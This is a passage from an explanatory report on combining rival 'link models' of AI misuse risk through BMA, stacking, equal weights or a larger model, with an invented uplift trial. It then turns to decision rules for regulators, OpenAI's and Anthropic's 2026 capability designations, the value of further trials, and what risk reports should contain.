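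Yao and colleagues also ran two regression tests, with samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions. The outcome depended weakly on 15 predictors. In the open test, each of the 15 candidates used a single predictor, so all were wrong. Stacking of distributions gave the best predictions at almost every sample size. BMA did better than choosing a single candidate, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew and BMA assigned all the weight to one candidate.

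In the closed test, the first candidate used one predictor, the next used two, and so on up to the true model with all 15. In the larger samples, nearly every method except BMA and selection by marginal likelihood found the true model. Those two predicted much worse, even though the test should have favored BMA, whose guarantee requires a closed set.

The parameter priors caused this. Each coefficient had a normal prior with a scale of 10, far wider than necessary, so every additional predictor lowered the marginal likelihood. BMA is optimal on average when the parameters are drawn from the prior, but these coefficients were not. With enough data, BMA should still favor the true model, but 200 observations were too few. For link models, including the right candidate is therefore not enough to make BMA work well if that candidate's parameter prior is poorly chosen.

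Stacking also performed poorly in this test when the sample was extremely small. Yao and colleagues found that their leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

### Stacking the invented trial

The three candidates in the invented trial have no unknown quantities, so pseudo-BMA gives the same weights as BMA: 0.25 for flat, 0.50 for gradual and 0.25 for threshold. Stacking gives the gradual link 0.68, so the combined prediction rises with the best-fitting slope, 0.17.

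The remaining 0.32 goes to the flat and threshold links. Every split between them predicts the trial equally well, so stacking gives no reason to prefer one. The averaged risk at a score of 0.9 is 40% if the flat link gets all of the 0.32 and 56% if the threshold link does. The software will still report a single split, which depends on where its search began. BMA uses no more information about these two links, but it divides the weight according to a stated prior that a regulator can question.

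Stacking weights also change a lot when the sample is small. The next table varies the number of successes among the 40 teams at a score of 0.5 and keeps the other result at 10 of 40. The number of successes at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 3, so all four values in the table are plausible.

| Successes at a score of 0.5 | Stacking weight, gradual | BMA weight, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
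| 12 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.76 |

The weights also depend on what counts as an observation. If the reviewer scores each group of 40 teams as one observation because the teams share a teacher, stacking puts all the weight on the gradual link even with 14 successes. This leaves only two observations, which are far too few to set weights for three candidates.

With plenty of data, stacking does better. In the earlier example, where the true slope is 0.12 and the reviewer has listed only slopes of 0 and 0.25, the ideal weight for the gradual link is 0.48, which gives the correct prediction of 35.8% at a score of 0.9. With 1,000 teams at each score, stacking would estimate this weight with a standard error of about 0.11, whereas BMA would usually put nearly all its weight on one wrong candidate.

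But that success at 0.9 depends on the true link being a straight line. Stacking optimises predictions at the scores in the trial, and weights chosen that way may not predict well at higher scores. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, hid both ends of a curve from several neural networks and tested them there. With the most accurate fitting method, the uncertainty ranges almost never contained the true curve.

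A stacking weight is also not a probability that a candidate is true. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, proved that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision as data accumulate if a true model exists, even one too complicated to write down. If nobody can conceive of a true model, the proof does not apply, and they treat the weights only as labels for different ways of combining predictions. A reviewer who stacks therefore cannot report a 68% chance that the gradual link is right, or use the weights to state the probability that the success rate exceeds some limit.

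The combined prediction still needs a check against the data. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, simulated new data from a stacked combination and compared them with real reading scores within subgroups of pupils. In an uplift trial, a reviewer could compare simulated and real success rates at each training site. If the real rates differ between sites much more than the simulated ones, all the candidates are missing a source of variation, and changing the weights won't fix that.

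### Candidates written by a language model

A reviewer might ask an AI system to write the candidate models. Large Language Bayes, which Justin Domke proposed in 2025, turns a written description of a problem into many small statistical programs and averages their results with BMA. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the BMA weights with stacking weights.

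They tested both on expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties. The AI system Qwen2.5 Coder wrote 250 programs for each hazard. They discarded duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and tested the combinations on 10 others.

| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, BMA | Test score, stacking |
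|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA gave one program nearly all the weight for each hazard, as it usually does with an open set. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but its predictions were no better. For hurricanes, it gave essentially no weight to the program that BMA had chosen, and the test score barely changed. Twenty counties were evidently too few to determine which programs deserved the weight. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are, and that they have not shown that the spread-out weights reflect the real uncertainty.

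Their method includes a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights, which is useful when candidates tie. In the invented trial, a very small penalty would split the spare 0.32 of weight equally between the flat and threshold links and bring the averaged risk to 48%. But the penalty also makes the weights depend on the model prior again, which stacking was supposed to avoid.

### Equal weights

The simplest alternative is to give every candidate the same weight. Economists have long found that an equally weighted average of forecasts predicts about as well as averages with estimated weights, and often better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004, after comparing forecasts of economic growth in seven countries.

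Combining forecasts with equal weights often works better than using estimated weights, which Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed in 2009 mainly to error in estimating the weights. Take two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, whose variances are 1 and 1.5. The ideal weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combination an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so the ideal weights are only slightly better. Estimating the weights adds 2.5 times the variance of the estimated weight to the combination's error variance. The result is worse than with equal weights if the estimated weight has a standard error above 0.1, and getting the standard error below 0.1 takes about 23 past forecasts.

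Few link models for AI risk will have close to 23 independent outcomes to test them against, so the case for equal weights is stronger here than in economics. SaferAI's nine-scenario study weighted its experts equally and had no outcome data for estimating better weights.

Equal weights have serious faults. The economists' forecasts mostly came from reasonable methods, but anyone can shift an equal average over link models by adding an absurd one. Equal weights also ignore strong evidence. After the biology trial, the odds for "no uplift" over "three times" were about 15 to 1 even with an uncertain baseline, so it would be unreasonable to keep weighting the two equally. Equal weights make the most sense across distinct arguments, once the reviewer has removed any candidate the data clearly contradict.

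### One larger model

Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid weighting altogether and fit one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For the invented trial, such a model could be

$$P(s) = 0.25 + \beta s + d\,[s \ge \tau]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the score $s$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $\beta$ and $d$ to zero gives the flat link, setting only $d$ to zero gives a gradual link, and setting only $\beta$ to zero gives a threshold. The model also covers everything in between, including the slope of 0.12 that defeated BMA. This fills the space between the corners, as Oelrich and colleagues recommend.

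It can also represent effects that add together, which an average cannot. Suppose an AI system causes 10 more successful attacks a year through better phishing and another 10 through better malware, and one candidate model covers only phishing while the other covers only malware. Both predict 10 more attacks, so every weighted average predicts 10, but the true figure is 20. Le and Clarke give a regression example of the same problem, in which requiring the weights to sum to one makes the prediction half as large as it should be.

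The larger model's prediction at a score of 0.9 still depends on the priors for $d$ and $\tau$, because the trial provides no evidence about jumps above 0.5. Smooth priors on $\beta$ and $d$ also rule out a link of exactly zero, as the regression in the biology trial does, and restoring that possibility amounts to BMA between two candidates. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* points out that analysts usually trust Bayesian methods for continuous quantities but not for lists of models, even though either kind of problem can be rewritten as the other. Nobody has yet produced a theory that covers both.

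Larger models are also harder to fit. Yao and colleagues tried one that estimated the weights and the candidates' parameters together. With 4 to 50 observations, it took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted worse.

A simple candidate can also be useful when a more flexible candidate includes it as a special case. One analysis used data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells to model the chance of switching to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible curve, but it gave 0.09 to a plain logistic curve that the flexible one included. The flexible curve had an implausible bend for households very close to a safe well, and the simple curve partly corrected it.

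### Which weighting to use

| Situation | Suggested weighting | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome data | Equal weights across distinct arguments, or stated model priors | The result is opinion, so print each candidate's estimate beside it |
| One small trial, with parameter priors that experts accept | BMA under several priors | Resample the groups to see how far the weights move |
| One small trial, with parameter priors that nobody can defend | Pseudo-BMA+ | It still needs independent groups to reweight |
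| Dozens of independent groups, and a new system inside the tested range | Stacking on left-out groups | The weights are not probabilities of truth |
| Candidates that differ mainly in the size of an effect, or whose effects add up | One larger model | It needs informative priors and enough data to fit |
| Candidates that tie on the data but disagree about the new system | No weighting by fit; report the candidates separately | Only outcome data nearer the new score can separate them |

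## Using the averaged estimate in a safety decision

When the data cannot separate the candidate models, a reviewer can report their predictions side by side, but a regulator still has to approve, restrict or hold back the AI system. Suppose, in the invented example, that the regulator will tolerate a success rate of up to 50% among criminals who use a system that scores 0.9. With equal model priors, the averaged prediction is 49%, so the system passes, even though a quarter of the weight is on the threshold link, which predicts 75%.

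A small change in the threshold link's prior would also reverse the pass. Raising it from 33% to 38% would push the average above 50%, and we cannot tell from the trial which prior is right.

An average is enough for some decisions. If criminals make a fixed number of attempts and every success does the same damage, expected damage is proportional to the averaged success rate, and the disagreement between candidates does not matter. But damage could rise faster than the success rate, for instance if easy successes attract more criminals. If damage rose with the square of the success rate, expected damage would be 13% higher than a calculation from the average alone. The threshold link would then account for 52% of the expected damage instead of 39%.

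A regulator who sets a limit presumably thinks that exceeding it is much worse than staying just below it, so the relevant number is the probability of exceeding it, which is 25% here. Murray and colleagues designed their cyber risk method to support claims of this kind, such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system scores above a certain level. A regulator could similarly require that the probability of a success rate above 50% be no more than 10%, and the system in the example would fail that requirement.

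Murray and colleagues also point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Three link models and 80 attempts cannot support a probability anywhere near that small, because any such figure would come almost entirely from the model prior.

### Weighing precaution against a missed danger

The 10% limit is arbitrary unless it reflects what each kind of mistake would cost. Let a precaution, such as restricting access, cost 1 unit whether or not it turns out to be necessary. Let a missed danger cost $L$ units, and assume for now that the precaution would prevent all of that loss. If $w$ is the total weight on links that exceed the tolerance, releasing the system without the precaution has an expected cost of $wL$. The regulator should act when

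$$wL > 1, \qquad \text{here} \quad 0.25\,L > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad L > 4$$

A regulator who thinks a missed danger is ten times as costly as the precaution should therefore act, although the average passes.

Few precautions prevent all the harm. If this one prevented only half, $L$ would have to exceed 8. A monitoring system that also prevented half the harm but cost only 0.1 units would be worthwhile for any $L$ above 0.8. The regulator can therefore require cheap measures well before the evidence justifies expensive ones.

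The rule makes the trade-off explicit and lets the response depend on both the weight and the stakes. Its main weakness is that $w$ depends heavily on the model prior. A reviewer who gives the threshold link a prior of 5% will act only if $L$ exceeds about 29, while one who gives it 50% will act if $L$ exceeds 2.5. $w$ also depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance were 45% instead of 50%, the gradual link's 47.5% would also count as dangerous, $w$ would rise to 0.75, and any $L$ above 1.3 would be enough to act.

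Nobody knows $L$ for a catastrophe. The developer loses sales when it restricts a system, but the public suffers most of the harm from a missed danger, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose too small an $L$. The regulator should therefore set it.

### Acting when a dangerous link cannot be ruled out

The alternative is to take precautions until the evidence rules out every dangerous link. This rule needs a cut-off, because BMA never reduces a candidate's weight to zero unless the observed data had zero probability under that candidate. Requiring action at any weight above 5% is equivalent to using the expected-loss rule with $L = 20$, and a 1% cut-off is equivalent to $L = 100$.

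A reviewer can keep the model prior out of the cut-off by using Bayes factors. For example, the reviewer could count a dangerous link as ruled out once the data are at least 20 times as probable under some other candidate. In the invented trial, the data are only twice as probable under the gradual link as under the threshold link, so the regulator would have to act.

This approach suits cases where a mistake would be irreversible and nobody can estimate how much harm it would do. The developer can relax a precaution after a better test, but it cannot recall a system once its files have been free for anyone to download. The approach also puts the burden of proof on the party best able to run the test.

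But the approach gives no weight to the downsides of precaution, which can include hindering people who would make the world safer. OpenAI, for example, expects the safeguards on its latest system to slow or stop some legitimate defensive security work. The approach is also easy to abuse, because anyone can write a link that jumps to 90% risk just above the highest tested score, and no data from lower scores will count against it. A regulator using this approach should ask for a plausible mechanism before including a link that predicts high risk. For very large values of $L$, the two rules lead to the same decisions, so the choice between them matters most for serious but limited harms such as ordinary ransomware.

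### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an AI system reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the system's agentic uses, including those in training.

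Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the system had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI planned to release Astra but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

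The evidence behind the designation was mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but that version of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

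If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical system under weaker controls. This is a good argument for acting early, though one correct alarm does not show how often such alarms are false. There may have been a false alarm in biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, and that it applied stronger safeguards. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear uplift for novices using leading systems from summer 2025. Since the trial was too small to exclude a modest effect, it does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

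OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology, the level for systems that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It compared four test scores with "indicative thresholds" taken from expert performance:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
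| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold. The tacit knowledge test is among them only because OpenAI deliberately assumes the worst case, that Astra would have correctly answered every question it refused. The company calls the High designation precautionary and says that laboratory uplift studies might change the conclusion.

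Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company admits it is hard to be fully confident whether a system passes CB-1. It treats its recent systems as having passed, including the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still applied tighter safeguards than it uses for weaker systems. Like the expected-loss rule, this approach separates the decision about what to do from the judgment about what is most likely.

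An average would have been a poor summary of some of the evidence behind the CB-2 judgment. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, which none of them chose. Anthropic did better by plotting each rating separately.

None of these capability assessments reports weights over rival link models, or a probability of harm that someone could average. Each company relies on a link model stated in words. OpenAI hypothesises that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and chooses its biology tests accordingly. Anthropic defines CB-2 on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. Experts could disagree with either assumption, and a reader cannot tell how much the conclusion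 would change if it were wrong.

A developer can also change such an assumption by rewriting the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that an earlier description of Anthropic's threshold covered any significant help to people developing new weapons, while the current one covers only replacing world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and he doubts that expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. Such a change is like giving all the weight to the "bottleneck elsewhere" candidate in the invented example. A reviewer should ask for results under both definitions, whether or not the new one is better.

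### Choosing the next measurement

The two links that matter most for the decision, flat and threshold, are still tied after 80 attempts. Suppose ten teams now attempt the task with a system that scores 0.9. The flat, gradual and threshold links expect 2.5, 4.75 and 7.5 successes. Multiplying each link's existing weight by the binomial probability it gives to the new result, and rescaling, produces these weights:

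| Successes out of 10 | Flat | Gradual | Threshold | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Ten attempts at the right score can therefore lower the average by 12 points or raise it by 21, whereas the first 80 moved it by less than half a point. These attempts can also make the average less dependent on the model prior. Before the new trial, a reviewer who gave the threshold link a prior of 5% would report an averaged risk of 41%, and one who gave it 50% would report 54%. After three successes in the trial, both would report 37%. After eight, they would report 56% and 72%, but would agree that the risk exceeds the tolerance.

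The expected-loss rule also gives the most that a regulator should pay for such a trial. Take $L$ to be 10. Without the trial, the best choice is to take the precaution, at a cost of 1. With it, the regulator can take the precaution only after six or more successes, which has a probability of about 39%. There is also a 2% chance that the threshold link is right but five or fewer teams succeed, in which case the regulator misses the danger. The expected cost is

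$$0.39 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 0.59$$

The trial is worth the difference, which is 0.41 units, or about two-fifths of the cost of the precaution. If the trial and the delay together cost less than that, the regulator should hold the system back and wait for the result.

The same calculation for another 80 attempts at the two lower scores gives a value of about 0.20 units, which seems high for a trial that cannot separate the flat and threshold links. The value arises because results that favor the gradual link reduce the weight on the other two, and the regulator may then drop the precaution. But a gradual rise at low scores is not evidence against a jump at high ones. If the reviewer adds a fourth candidate that rises gradually and then jumps above 0.8, and gives all four equal priors, the combined weight of the two links with a jump is always exactly half, whatever happens at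 the lower scores. The extra 80 attempts then have no value for this decision, while attempts at 0.9 remain valuable.

Ten attempts provide this much information only if the teams are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between teams, they provide about as much as five independent attempts.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning informally. For systems that do not advance the frontier, it may skip uplift trials because they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a system has crossed a threshold if the system already has the matching safeguards. Both policies are reasonable, since a measurement that cannot change a decision has little value to the decision-maker. However, an outsider can check the reasoning only if the developer states which result would have changed its decision. A trial that would not lead to tighter safeguards might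 also show that the existing ones are unnecessary, or help to choose between link models for the next system.

### What to report and what to ask for

The table below lists what a report on an averaged risk should contain and gives the entries for the invented example as it stood before the ten extra attempts.

| What to report | Entry for the invented example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
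| The candidates and who proposed them | Flat, gradual and threshold, all written by one reviewer before the trial | Does a serious expert hold a view that is missing? Are any two candidates the same argument? |
| Each candidate's own prediction | 25%, 47.5% and 75% at a score of 0.9 | Which of them exceed the tolerance? |
| Model priors | One-third each | How far does the answer move under other priors? Here it runs from 40% to 70%. |
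| Parameter priors | None, because every number was fixed | Were the fixed numbers justified? A free slope cuts the gradual link's weight from 0.50 to 0.33. |
| Outcome data and their dependence | 10 of 40 at 0.2, 14 of 40 at 0.5, nothing at 0.9 | Did teams share teachers or equipment? How far is the new system from the tested ones? |
| Weights under at least two methods | BMA: 0.25, 0.50, 0.25. Stacking: 0.68 for gradual, with the rest undetermined | Do the methods lead to the same decision? |
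| The result without each candidate | 57% without flat, 50% without gradual, 40% without threshold | Would removing one candidate reverse the decision? |
| The decision rule | Tolerance of 50%, and the chosen $L$ | Did someone fix both before seeing the results? |

The example does badly on several rows. The averaged risk ranges from 40% to 56% depending on how stacking divides the undetermined weight, and the tolerance lies within that range. Leaving out the flat link, the candidate that least supports concern about the system, raises the estimate to 57% and reverses the decision. A regulator who saw only "49%, within tolerance" would not know that the decision depends on these choices.

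The averaged risk estimate depends on which candidate models are included, so it matters who proposed each one. A developer that wants to release a system could lower the estimate by adding near-copies of the flat link. Asking outside experts to propose candidates before the developer sees the outcome data makes this harder.

The reviewer also needs enough access to check the entries. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR received non-public material from Anthropic. Anthropic argued in that section that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic system, automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. A reviewer can find the support for a risk estimate inadequate without having a better estimate. For an averaged risk, it would be enough to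 find that the decision depends on a prior nobody has defended.
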